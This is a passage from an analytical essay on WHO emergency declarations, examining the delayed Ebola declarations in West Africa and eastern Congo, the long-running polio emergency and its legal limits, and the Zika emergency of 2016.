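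For a few weeks he seemed to be right. In May new cases declined in Guinea, and Liberia went 21 days without any, so MSF moved its Liberian team back to Guinea. Meanwhile the virus was spreading in Sierra Leone, though investigators working with the health ministry there had found nothing. Sierra Leone confirmed its first case on 26 May. By early June the epidemic had passed the previous record of 425 cases, set in Uganda in 2000.

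Dilorenzo (2014), in *Doctors Without Borders*, reported on 20 June that MSF's director of operations considered the epidemic "totally out of control". MSF had counted more than 60 places where the virus was spreading and said it could not respond to them all. At the end of June, it told a Geneva meeting of WHO's network of outbreak responders that Liberia could still stop the epidemic if help came at once. Its emergency coordinator later said that meetings had taken place but action had not.

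MSF had reason to defend its own record, but it also admits in its report that it was slow to use its full capacity. The governments made the work harder. Guinea's president complained in May that MSF was spreading panic to raise money. In June, according to MSF, Sierra Leone's government told WHO to report only laboratory-confirmed deaths.

### What WHO's internal documents show

WHO staff in Africa understood the danger early, according to internal emails and memos that the Associated Press (AP) obtained and reported in March 2015 (CBS News, *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*). In mid-April 2014, when Guinea had at least 100 deaths, an Ebola specialist in WHO's Africa office asked Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Pierre Formenty, a leading WHO expert on the disease, went to Conakry, found patients with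 no known link to other cases, and concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden.

On 4 June a WHO scientist, Lucien Manga, wrote to Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases in Geneva. He told her that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency, and he asked for her advice. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the disease and might harm the countries concerned. She preferred "other diplomatic means for now".

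Five days later Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda, who had led the response to H1N1, and other colleagues sent Chan a memo warning that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They also advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". In internal discussions, officials also worried about the economies of the three affected countries and about the October pilgrimage to Mecca, since Saudi Arabia might turn away Muslims from Guinea.

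Guinea's government gave WHO some reason for caution. It shared only confirmed cases with the organization, which made the epidemic look smaller. Formenty wrote in a trip report that Guinean officials wanted to reassure foreigners working in the mines. A government spokesman told the AP that Guinea had never tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris said that "political considerations did not play a role" in the timing of the declaration and that the press had misread the documents, according to CTV News. The documents record the advice Chan received but do not establish her own reasons. But Briand defended the postponement to the AP on the same grounds she had given in June, and said that for developing countries a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". Chan's account is also hard to reconcile with the memo. She said that the first sign of a possible global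 emergency came in late July, when a man dying of Ebola flew from Liberia to Nigeria, but her staff had told her on 10 June that three more countries were at risk.

Overwork also contributed to the delay. WHO was already dealing with the spread of polio, for which Chan had declared a PHEIC in May, and with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a lung disease that had killed about 200 people. WHO's outbreak department had shrunk by about a fifth in 2013.

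None of this prevented Chan from convening an Emergency Committee for advice. She did not need any government's permission, and she had already done so repeatedly for MERS. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) counts nine MERS meetings, none of which led to a declaration, and argues that they kept the disease on governments' agendas. A meeting on Ebola in April or June could have done the same. The fear of a "hostile act" therefore kept WHO from taking this milder step as well as from making an early declaration.

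### The declaration of August 2014 and the travel bans

On 30 July Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, told Chan in Geneva that she had the authority to declare an emergency and needed to use it. The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 6 and 7 August and heard from Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria. Its members unanimously agreed that the epidemic was a PHEIC. They cited the virus's deadliness, its spread in communities and clinics, and the weakness of the health systems facing it. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, when countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths (WHO, 2014).

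The case in Nigeria was the only fundamentally new development for the committee to consider. Three countries already had the virus in early June, and their health systems were no stronger then than when the committee met.

In her temporary recommendations, Chan asked the affected states to screen departing travellers for fever and other states not to impose a general ban on travel or trade. More than 40 countries nevertheless went beyond this advice. That autumn, for instance, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which reviewed WHO's performance, reported that very few of these governments told WHO about their measures, although the Regulations require it, and that some gave no justification when WHO asked for one. The restrictions damaged the three economies and obstructed the arrival of staff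 and supplies.

Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, saw the bans as evidence that the declaration had frightened people when it should have brought help. He was partly right, but several airlines had suspended flights to the region before the declaration on 8 August, and neighbouring countries had already restricted travel. The virus caused much of the fear, so withholding the declaration would have prevented only some of the closures. A more lasting problem is the example the bans set for other governments. In CMAJ's *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015), Barbara Stocking, who chaired the panel, says that bans "frighten people out of declaring", and Liu adds that a country that reports cholera becomes the pariah of its region.

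### What the 2015 inquiries found

Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, led a panel of six outside experts. Chan appointed them in March 2015 because WHO's Executive Board had asked for an independent assessment. In its first report, in May, the panel could not explain why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress (2015). By July it had an explanation, and it called the delays in declaring the PHEIC "significant and unjustifiable".

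The panel blamed WHO, the affected governments and the rest of the world. The affected governments had at first denied the extent of the outbreak, and reporting on the spread of the virus was unreliable. Other governments ignored the warnings because earlier Ebola outbreaks had stayed small. Experienced WHO staff had reported the danger, but senior leaders either did not receive the reports or did not understand what they meant. The panel found that officials were reluctant to challenge governments and worried about the effects on trade. This is close to what the AP's documents show, and it makes Harris's denial difficult to accept.

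The panel also listed the criticism that WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1. After being accused of exaggerating a mild pandemic, WHO's leaders became slower to raise the alarm over a disease that killed far more of the people it infected. In 2011 the Fineberg review had proposed a reserve health workforce and a $100 million contingency fund, but governments let both proposals lapse. Stocking's panel concluded that the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if governments had carried out the 2011 recommendations.

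The second inquiry was independent of WHO. The Harvard Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine convened 19 experts under Peter Piot, who helped discover the Ebola virus in 1976. They published their report in *Will Ebola change the game* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015). The members included David Heymann, a former head of outbreak response at WHO, and Sophie Delaunay of MSF, which had been in open dispute with WHO. Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015) calls the analysis scathing and especially hard on WHO. Ashish Jha, the Harvard institute's director, called the delay in sounding the alarm the most egregious failure.

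The two inquiries agreed about the delay but proposed different remedies. Stocking's panel wanted the Director-General to keep the decision but show more independence and courage, and it proposed an intermediate alert below a PHEIC. Moon and colleagues wanted to give the decision to a standing committee protected from political pressure. Their proposal addresses the problem more directly, since courage is hard to guarantee in an official whom governments elect. Some pressure would have remained, because governments would still have had a say in choosing the committee. Member states did not adopt the proposal.

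WHO welcomed the findings of Stocking's panel, and Chan convened a Review Committee in August 2015 to consider the panel's ideas on the Regulations. Member states set up a contingency fund for emergencies and, in 2016, a single emergencies programme within WHO. They did not change the rules on who declares a PHEIC or penalise any government for its travel ban.

### Ending the West African emergency

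The Emergency Committee met nine times. On 29 March 2016, after a teleconference of less than three hours, it advised Chan to end the emergency, and she did so the same day. By then, the epidemic had caused more than 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths.

Each of the three countries had gone 42 days, twice the longest usual incubation period, without a case from the original chains of infection, and had then completed 90 days of closer surveillance. Guinea reached that point only two days before the meeting. The virus had not disappeared, because it can survive in the semen of recovered men, in some cases for more than a year. Health workers had found 12 new clusters that began in this way, and one, in Guinea, was still active. WHO (2016) reported that responders had identified nearly 1,000 contacts of patients in that cluster, 142 of them at high risk.

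*WHO announces the end of the Ebola public health emergency* (Global & Disaster Medicine, 2016) reproduces a statement of the committee's reasons. The members judged that transmission was no longer extraordinary, that the risk of international spread was low and that the three countries could respond to new outbreaks quickly. They relied on the first 11 clusters, none of which had gone beyond two generations of cases. Like the H1N1 committee, they were in effect applying the definition of a PHEIC.

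Within days of the committee's judgement, an infected woman travelled from Guinea to Monrovia, the Liberian capital, and died there. Two of her children also caught the virus. Liberia contained the outbreak, and both countries were free of Ebola by June. A stricter committee might have waited for the Guinean cluster to end, but waiting would have prolonged the stigma on three countries that were coping. The committee asked governments that still had travel and trade restrictions to lift them immediately.

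Aylward said in CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to Ebola public health emergency* that ending the PHEIC would not change WHO's involvement over the next couple of years and that more than 1,000 people were still working in the region. New flare-ups would count as grade 2 crises on WHO's internal scale of emergencies, which is separate from the Regulations.

### Three refusals over eastern Congo

Congo's health ministry reported a new Ebola outbreak in North Kivu province on 1 August 2018. Conditions there were in some ways better than in West Africa, because Congolese doctors had dealt with Ebola before and had an experimental vaccine that had worked well in a trial in Guinea. But armed groups controlled parts of the province, and many residents distrusted the government and the foreigners who came to help.

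The committee for this outbreak met eight times. The counts below include confirmed and probable cases, except the October 2019 count, which includes only confirmed cases.

| Meeting | Cases | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 | 139 | No PHEIC |
| 12 April 2019 | about 1,200 | about 750 | No PHEIC |
| 14 June 2019 | about 2,100 | about 1,400 | No PHEIC |
| 17 July 2019 | about 2,500 | about 1,700 | PHEIC declared |
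| 18 October 2019 | 3,114 | 2,123 | PHEIC continued |
| 12 February 2020 | about 3,400 | about 2,250 | PHEIC continued |
| 14 April 2020 | about 3,450 | about 2,270 | PHEIC continued |
| 26 June 2020 | 3,470 | 2,287 | PHEIC ended |

In October 2018 the committee advised against declaring an emergency, relying mainly on "the strength and tempo of current response operations", according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*. Its chair was Robert Steffen, a Swiss travel medicine specialist who had been vice-chair of the West African committee. The experts also noted that "not a single case has been exported" (Ravelo, 2018, *No emergency declaration for Ebola, WHO says*). Neither reason is strong under the Regulations. Article 1 requires only a risk of international spread, and WHO rated the risk to neighbouring countries as very high at the time. The response was also partly international, with WHO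 staff, foreign vaccine and logistical help from the UN peacekeeping mission.

By April the number of cases had risen more than fivefold. The committee expressed deep concern about the recent increase and about possible spread to neighbouring countries (WHO 2019), but advised against a PHEIC because it saw no "added benefit" in a declaration at that stage. A week later gunmen attacked a hospital in Butembo, a city at the centre of the outbreak, and killed Richard Mouzoko, a Cameroonian epidemiologist working for WHO.

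Ebola spread to Uganda in June with a family returning from a funeral in Congo, and Ugandan officials announced on 11 June that a five-year-old boy had the virus. The committee met three days later and again advised against declaring an emergency, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019). This time it conceded that the outbreak was an extraordinary event with a risk of international spread, but it considered the remaining condition unmet because formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response.

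Preben Aavitsland, the Norwegian epidemiologist who chaired the June meeting, told reporters that the committee saw nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a great deal to lose. It feared that other governments might close their borders and that airlines might stop flying to Congo. This would hamper the response and hurt an already poor region whose people lived by trading across the border with Uganda and Rwanda. Closed crossings could also push travellers onto unofficial paths where no one would check them for fever. The West African bans had shown that governments might ignore advice to keep their borders open.

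### The "added benefit" argument

Health lawyers, including Lawrence Gostin, who had served on the Harvard and London panel, objected that the committee was applying a test of its own. The definition of a PHEIC does not require that declaring one would help. The members had accepted the other conditions in June, so they could reject a PHEIC only by finding that the outbreak did not even potentially require a coordinated response, which they could not argue while WHO was coordinating one.

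They judged instead whether temporary recommendations would be useful. This reverses the order in the Regulations, under which the Director-General first decides whether an emergency exists and then issues recommendations that suit it.

The committee's defenders can cite Article 12(4), which requires the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic, and the Regulations' aim of controlling disease without needless disruption to travel and trade. On this view, an official who expects a declaration to cause border closures is entitled to withhold it.

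That reading is weak, because Annex 2 counts the risk of travel or trade restrictions as a reason to notify WHO. The Regulations deal with excessive border measures separately, through Article 43 and the content of the recommendations. If the prospect of bans could justify withholding a declaration, the governments most likely to break the rules could delay the warning to everyone else.

The fear of closures was reasonable as policy, but it was a mistake to present a judgement about consequences as a finding that the legal conditions were not met. A committee that openly said "this is an emergency, but we advise against declaring it" would have exposed its reasoning to challenge, though the Regulations give no clear authority for such advice either. Tedros could have rejected the advice on all three occasions, since the final decision was his.

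### Goma and the declaration of July 2019

On 14 July 2019 Congo confirmed a case in Goma, a city of almost two million people that borders Rwanda and has an international airport. The patient was a pastor who had travelled by bus from Butembo. The committee met on 17 July and advised declaring an emergency, which Tedros did that day. The members cited the Goma case, renewed spread in places that had seemed under control, and the persistence of the epidemic after almost a year. They were also disappointed that funding delays had held back the response.

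The Goma case made international spread more likely but changed little in law, since the committee had accepted in June that this risk existed, and Ebola had by then already appeared in another country. The members had probably come to believe that not declaring an emergency would do more harm than declaring one. That harm included a lack of funding. In June WHO was $54 million short of the $98 million it needed for the six months to July, which weakens the view that outside attention could add nothing.

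Congo's health minister, Oly Ilunga, accepted the decision but said he hoped it had not resulted from pressure by groups wanting to raise money for humanitarian organisations. He resigned within days, after the president took control of the response away from him.

Some of the predicted harm followed, though not on the scale of 2014. Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to Congolese pilgrims before the hajj, and Rwanda briefly closed its crossing with Goma on 1 August after more cases appeared there. The committee had urged governments to keep borders and trade routes open, but the epidemic was also confined almost entirely to two provinces, so it is hard to know whether governments had learned restraint or felt less threatened.

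A week after the declaration, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. Devex reported that promised funds were still arriving slowly when the committee renewed the emergency in October. By then health workers were finding about 15 confirmed cases a week, down from about 80 in July.

### The end in June 2020

Congo expected to declare the outbreak over in April 2020, 42 days after its last known patient had recovered. On 10 April, days before the planned declaration, doctors confirmed a new case in the city of Beni. The committee met on 14 April and advised Tedros to keep the PHEIC. Congo restarted the 42-day count and declared the outbreak over on 25 June, and Tedros ended the PHEIC the next day.

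Tedros waited until later in the outbreak than Chan had in 2016, when she ended the West African emergency with a cluster still active. The Regulations allowed both choices. Tedros had less reason to hurry, since the April case had shown how a single undetected chain could restart transmission. The emergency status was also doing little visible harm by then, because COVID-19 had already closed borders almost everywhere.

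The government had meanwhile announced a separate Ebola outbreak in Équateur province, in western Congo, on 1 June. Because the two outbreaks were separate, the North Kivu emergency could end while the one in Équateur continued. Tedros did not declare a new PHEIC for Équateur, and Congo declared that outbreak over in November after 130 cases.

### Whether the delays cost lives

Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO representative in Congo, told the AP that people had died in West Africa "because things were not done". The review article *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* reports that four panels examined the international response and all concluded that WHO's slowness contributed significantly to the failure to contain the epidemic. These findings concern the whole response, so they do not isolate the effect of the missing declaration.

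People certainly died because the response was slow. In the summer of 2014 the number of cases was doubling roughly every two to four weeks. By the end of August MSF's largest centre in Monrovia was opening for only 30 minutes each morning, to fill the beds of patients who had died overnight. The mathematical epidemiologist Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that extra treatment beds had prevented about 57,000 infections in Sierra Leone, and that opening them a month earlier would have prevented about 12,500 more. Ebola killed well over a third of those infected, so this implies thousands of avoidable deaths in Sierra Leone alone.

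The estimate concerns beds, which a declaration does not provide. A PHEIC comes with no budget and gives WHO no power to send doctors. In 2014 WHO also had no emergency fund that a declaration could release. MSF described the declaration as a switch that unlocked funding and expertise, but also reported that help was slow to arrive for weeks afterwards. Liu was still pleading for teams on 2 September. The UN Security Council passed its resolution on Ebola on 18 September, two days after President Obama announced the deployment of some 3,000 troops to West Africa. By then countries had reported about 5,000 cases.

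Fear of the virus reaching rich countries may have mattered more than the legal status. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* attributes the mobilisation to people realising that the epidemic could easily spread beyond Africa. MSF reached a similar view, but two of the events it mentions, the infections diagnosed in Dallas and Spain, came after the declaration and the first large pledges. The evacuation of infected American aid workers fits the timing better.

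An earlier declaration would probably have saved some lives in West Africa. In late August, aid agencies other than MSF estimated that they needed two to three months to train staff for Ebola work. If governments and agencies had begun in June, some of those teams would have arrived before the worst weeks in Monrovia. But nobody can show that a declaration in June would have prompted them to start. MSF's appeals that month were public and specific, and governments did not act on them while only three poor countries were affected. No one has produced a credible count of the deaths caused by the late declaration rather than by the late aid.

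The argument that late declaration did harm is weaker for eastern Congo. Responders there had a vaccine, which they eventually gave to more than 300,000 people, and they had been at work for almost a year before Tedros declared the emergency in July 2019. Cases fell afterwards, but Congo changed the leadership of its response that month, and the epidemic had already been declining in some towns. The shortage of money before the declaration is the best evidence that the earlier refusals to declare an emergency did harm. Declaring sooner could have helped with funding, but not with the attacks on clinics or the distrust that kept patients at home.

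## Polio and Zika: an emergency that has not ended and one that ended in nine months

In 2014, Margaret Chan declared an emergency for polio, a disease that WHO was close to eradicating, three months before she declared one for Ebola. The polio emergency is still in force more than twelve years later. In February 2016 she declared another over a cluster of birth defects in Brazil that doctors suspected was caused by the Zika virus. She ended it that November. Researchers had confirmed the link by then, but the virus was still spreading.

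### Why Chan declared an emergency over polio

Polio mainly affects young children and spreads through faeces and contaminated water. Roughly one in 200 infections leads to permanent paralysis, but most cause no symptoms, so the virus can travel a long way before anyone notices it. In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate the disease by 2000 and created the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership led by WHO, Rotary International, the CDC and UNICEF. The initiative missed its deadline, and in October 2011 its monitoring board warned that failure would be the most expensive in the history of public health, according to *The path towards polio eradication over 40 years of the Expanded Program*. The following May the Assembly declared a "programmatic emergency", a term with no meaning under the IHR.

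By 2013 only Afghanistan, Nigeria and Pakistan had never interrupted transmission of wild (naturally occurring) poliovirus. *Progress Toward Polio Eradication* (Moturi, Porter and colleagues, 2014) counted 416 cases in 2013, up from 223 in 2012, with outbreaks in five countries that had been free of the disease. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* describes how the virus reached Somalia from Nigeria, and Syria, Egypt and Israel from Pakistan, with no sign of transmission in the countries between.

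The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 28 and 29 April 2014 and unanimously advised that the spread of polio was a PHEIC. WHO (2014) gives the committee's reasons. International spread had caused 60% of the cases at the end of 2013, and the virus had crossed three more borders in early 2014, when transmission is normally low. There had been almost no international spread between January 2012 and early 2013. The committee warned that the eradication effort could fail, and that many polio-free countries at war would struggle to respond if the virus returned. Chan accepted the advice and declared the emergency on 5 May.

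Moturi and colleagues counted only 82 polio cases worldwide between January and 20 May 2014, while Ebola had already killed more than 100 people in Guinea without prompting a declaration. The committee expected almost no spread of polio, so it considered a few dozen cases in new places extraordinary. Chan also had less to fear from the affected governments, because all of them had signed up to eradication and nine took part in the committee's first session.

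Chan asked the three countries then exporting the virus, Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria, to ensure that residents had a dose of vaccine before travelling abroad and carried a certificate of vaccination. She asked seven other infected countries only to encourage vaccination, and all ten to declare polio a national emergency at the level of the head of state or government. According to *Achieving the end game*, an article on vaccine diplomacy in Pakistan, WHO issued the PHEIC primarily to stimulate political advocacy and to use its powers under the IHR. The Regulations do not list advocacy as a ground for a declaration, but Chan did not need that ground because the virus was crossing borders and governments had to coordinate their vaccination.

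### Twelve years of renewals

The polio committee has met 45 times, most recently on 14 May 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The emergency has remained in effect after every meeting. GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status* (2026) confirms that the Director-General extended the recommendations again after the May meeting.

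Cases have not fallen steadily in that time. In the table below, the figures for 2014, 2017 and 2019 come from WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020), the 2021 figure from GPEI's own count, the 2024 figure from WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and the 2025 total from VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). The last row adds Afghanistan's 50 cases by early November, from The Tribune's *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026), and Pakistan's 12 by 4 December, from Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026).

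| Year | Wild polio cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 359 |
| 2017 | 22 |
| 2019 | 176 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | 52 |
| 2026, to early December | at least 62 |

Low case numbers have not been enough to end the polio emergency. Cases were few in 2017, and WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) notes that transmission of the wild virus had fallen to low levels, but the committee did not advise ending the emergency in either year. Cases rose again after both.

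The emergency has also grown in scope since Chan's declaration, which concerned the wild virus. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can pass between unvaccinated people and, over many months, regain the ability to paralyse. By early 2016 the committee was also reviewing these vaccine-derived viruses, according to WHO's *Statement on the 8th IHR Emergency Committee meeting regarding the international spread* (2016). They now cause far more cases than the wild virus. WHO counted 202 vaccine-derived cases in 2025, and its laboratories found such viruses in 27 countries. Since the emergency covers both kinds, eradicating the wild virus would not by itself end it.

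WHO's statement on the 44th meeting, held in January 2026, gives the fullest recent account of the committee's reasons. The wild virus was still spreading in southern Afghanistan, in Karachi and in the south of Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, and had become established in other parts of Pakistan, including Lahore. In Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, insecurity kept vaccinators from reaching more than 250,000 children. Wastewater in Hamburg had contained virus related to a strain found in Kandahar. Vaccine-derived virus was spreading around Lake Chad and in the Horn of Africa. In northern Yemen, more than 4.5 million young children lacked protection. The members agreed unanimously that the situation was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

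Nearly all of these reasons concern the risk of international spread, which nobody disputes. They do not explain why the situation is still extraordinary when the committee has described it in similar terms every few months.

However, the committee had good grounds to distrust encouraging figures. An audit in Karachi had found that vaccinators were missing more children than the programme's data showed. Border closures had also stopped Afghan samples from reaching the laboratory in Islamabad since October 2025, and the committee warned that the untested backlog might change the figures. The committee had counted nine Afghan cases for 2025, and VOA later reported 21.

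Events later in 2026 supported its caution. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports a WHO review that found only four wild cases so far that year. The committee unanimously advised another extension and stressed that fewer cases did not prove that vaccination was good enough to eradicate the virus. The newspaper dates the extension from 21 August, although GPEI gives May for the one that followed the 45th meeting. Three of the four cases were in Afghanistan, where GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) put the year's total at 35 on 7 October. VOA links the rise there to the Taliban's ban on house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, after which parents had to bring children to mosques and other sites. The committee attributed the end of house-to-house campaigns to security concerns but, like VOA, concluded that many of the youngest children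 were going without vaccine.

### The limit in Article 15(3)

The Assembly met two weeks after Chan's declaration and again in May 2015. Under the plain wording of Article 15(3), temporary recommendations end at the second Assembly after an emergency is declared, so the polio recommendations should have lapsed in May 2015. WHO has continued to extend them.

The limit applies to the recommendations, not to the PHEIC. But the Regulations require the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations once there is a PHEIC, so if an emergency outlasts the limit, he must give advice that he may no longer renew. The drafters probably assumed that no emergency would last that long.

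In its October 2020 statement, the committee acknowledged concerns about the length of the emergency but did not say who had raised them. It replied that the situation was still extraordinary, the risk of spread was increasing and countries still needed to coordinate. The reply dealt with the facts and did not address Article 15(3).

WHO could still defend itself on procedural grounds. After the October 2020 meeting, the Director-General, Tedros, "determined" that polio continued to be a PHEIC and extended the recommendations from that date. If every such decision counts as a new determination, the two-Assembly period restarts every few months. But then the limit could never take effect while the committee kept meeting, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have included it. A better argument is that the vaccine-derived outbreaks are a different event from the one Chan declared an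 emergency in 2014. But WHO added them to the existing emergency instead of ending it and declaring a new one, which would have started a fresh period.

WHO can keep extending the polio emergency despite this weakness because no court reviews the extensions, and the governments that could complain to the Assembly have mostly wanted the eradication effort to succeed.

### Whether the polio emergency should end

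The strongest case for ending the polio emergency is that WHO could use standing recommendations instead. These cover health measures for "routine or periodic application", and either the Director-General or a state can propose them (American Society of International Law, 2024). Vaccinating travellers from infected countries is a routine measure, and WHO could keep recommending it this way without a PHEIC, as it has done with its COVID-19 advice since 2023. The emergency committee has come close to accepting this argument. In March 2022 it recognised the importance of exploring "alternative IHR measures in the future", but it unanimously advised another extension (WHO, *Statement of the thirty-first Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2022).

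Keeping a PHEIC in force for twelve years may also weaken later declarations, because health ministers have less reason to treat the next one as urgent. The polio PHEIC mainly burdens Pakistanis and Afghans, since WHO now asks their governments to stop any resident without proof of vaccination from leaving the country.

Supporters of keeping the emergency can argue that it gives WHO regular access to governments. Every few months, health officials from infected countries have to explain to outside experts what they have done, and the recommendation that heads of government treat polio as a national emergency helps vaccination programmes compete with other priorities. Ending the PHEIC could also suggest to donors that the work was nearly finished, when the committee was already worried about money. These concerns are reasonable, but under the Regulations the decision depends on whether the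 event still meets the definition of a PHEIC, not on the effects of ending it. The committee on Ebola in eastern Congo made a similar error in 2019 when it let the expected effects of a declaration decide whether an emergency existed. Legally, the better course would be to move polio to standing recommendations, but the rise in Afghan cases makes late 2026 a bad time to do so.

The committee has written exact rules for when a single country may stop following the recommendations, but no comparable rule exists for ending the emergency as a whole. A country generally counts as infected until 12 months after its last detection, plus one month for testing and reporting, and then spends another 12 months on a watch list.

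### The commission that certifies eradication

A separate body, the Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, decides whether polio is gone. It has six members, according to GPEI's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026), and each leads the certification commission for one of WHO's regions. The regional commissions examine evidence collected by national committees. One member, David Salisbury, chaired WHO's vaccine advisory group during the H1N1 pandemic.

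The commission adopted its main test in 1995. The test requires at least three years in which no wild virus is found anywhere, in patients or in the environment, with surveillance good enough to detect it. Laboratories and vaccine factories must also destroy their stocks of the virus or hold them under strict security. The commission can adjust the test. It certified the three types of wild virus separately, although the original aim was to certify them together, and GPEI's 2024 timetable allowed only about two years between the last case and certification. Still, a government can know in advance roughly what it must prove, and the burden of proof lies with those who claim that the virus is gone.

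This makes certification slow. The last known case of wild type 2 virus was in 1999, and the commission declared it eradicated in 2015. Type 3 was last seen in 2012 and certified as eradicated in 2019. Five of the six regions have been certified free of the wild virus, from the Americas in 1994 to Africa in August 2020, four years after Nigeria's last cases. Only the region that includes Afghanistan and Pakistan has not been certified.

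The commission and the Emergency Committee can reach different conclusions about the same country because the commission assesses whether the virus has stopped circulating in a region, while the committee assesses whether it might spread between countries. Europe has been certified polio-free since 2002, but Germany is on the committee's list of infected states because of the wastewater samples from Hamburg.

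The history of type 2 shows that a correct certificate can still lead to a harmful decision. In April 2016, after the commission had declared type 2 eradicated, countries stopped using the oral vaccine against it, because by then only the vaccine could start new outbreaks of that type. Wild type 2 has not returned. But immunity among young children fell and vaccine-derived type 2 spread. WHO noted in its 2020 statement that it had caused more cases than wild poliovirus in every year since the withdrawal, and it caused 192 of the 202 vaccine-derived cases in 2025. The commission was right about eradication, which was the question in its remit, but health officials deciding whether it was safe to stop using the vaccine overestimated how well other vaccination would protect children.

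### Zika: an emergency over an unexplained cluster

Zika is a mosquito-borne virus first isolated in Uganda in 1947. Most people who catch it have no symptoms, and the rest usually have a mild fever and a rash. Brazil confirmed local transmission in May 2015. Later that year, doctors in the north-east noticed an unusual number of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head that often goes with severe brain damage. By the end of January 2016, Brazil had reported 4,783 suspected cases of microcephaly or related malformations since October, against an average of 163 a year between 2001 and 2014. Some of the increase came from doctors looking harder, and Brazil had rejected more than half of the suspected cases it had finished investigating.

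Guillain-Barré syndrome had become more common in French Polynesia during its own Zika outbreak in 2013 and 2014. In this syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause temporary paralysis. When doctors there reviewed their records, they also found an unusual number of babies with brain malformations.

In January 2016 Daniel Lucey and Lawrence Gostin urged Chan in the medical journal JAMA to convene a committee at once, citing her delay over Ebola. The committee met on 1 February under David Heymann, the former head of outbreak response at WHO. It advised that the cluster of microcephaly and other neurological disorders was a PHEIC, and Chan declared one that day.

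The emergency therefore covered the cluster and its possible causes, not Zika itself. Heymann explained that Zika alone would not have qualified, because the infection was usually mild. In The Lancet, he and colleagues wrote that the 2014 Ebola declaration was based on what scientists knew about that virus, whereas the Zika declaration was based on what they did not know. In line with this reasoning, Chan's first recommendations were that governments standardise how they counted microcephaly and speed up research into its causes. She advised against general restrictions on travel or trade.

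Declaring an emergency on a suspicion was an unusual but sound use of the Regulations. The definition requires only a risk to other states, and if the suspicion was right, pregnant women faced the same threat in every country with the mosquito that spreads Zika. Proof would have taken months, and thousands of infected women would have given birth in that time.

A study of 42 patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome in French Polynesia, published at the end of February, found that all of them had neutralising antibodies to Zika, compared with 56% of a control group. In March the committee advised that pregnant women should avoid areas with Zika outbreaks. In April a CDC team concluded that the virus causes microcephaly, and by September a WHO expert panel agreed that infection in pregnancy was a cause of brain abnormalities in babies and that the virus could trigger Guillain-Barré syndrome.

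### An ending while the virus was still spreading

At its fifth meeting, on 18 November 2016, the committee advised that Zika and its consequences were a lasting public health problem that still needed intense action, but were no longer a PHEIC. Because research had established the link with microcephaly, the members wanted WHO to replace the emergency response with a long-term programme with its own staff and money. Chan ended the emergency the same day.

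By then more than 60 countries and territories had reported mosquito-borne transmission since 2015, and countries had confirmed about 2,300 babies with microcephaly linked to the virus, most of them in Brazil. The southern summer, when mosquitoes multiply, was about to begin. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, asked why WHO had not waited a few months to see whether the virus would surge again. Gostin called the decision unwise. He said that governments had responded sluggishly even during the emergency, and that ending it would give them and their donors a reason to do less.

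Peter Salama, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, replied that WHO was not downgrading Zika. He said both the virus and WHO's response were here to stay.

The reply is convincing if the emergency was only about an unexplained cluster, which had now been explained. But proof of the link also confirmed a danger to other countries that had only been suspected in February. The committee's request for a worldwide programme suggests that governments still needed to coordinate. The only condition that plausibly no longer held was that the event be extraordinary. That was legally enough to end the emergency, as it had been for H1N1 in 2010 and Ebola in March 2016.

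Fauci's fear did not come true. In the first months of 2017 Brazil recorded about 95% fewer Zika cases than a year earlier, and in May it ended its own national emergency. The committee could not have known this in November, and the decline was probably due more to widespread immunity than to anything WHO did. Gostin's warning about money is harder to test. Vaccine research did slow down, and the French company Sanofi dropped its vaccine in 2017, but falling case numbers had also made trials difficult, because too few volunteers were likely to catch the virus. The end of the PHEIC changed little for the families of affected children in north-eastern Brazil, who still needed care that the state often failed to provide, as Human Rights Watch reported in July 2017.

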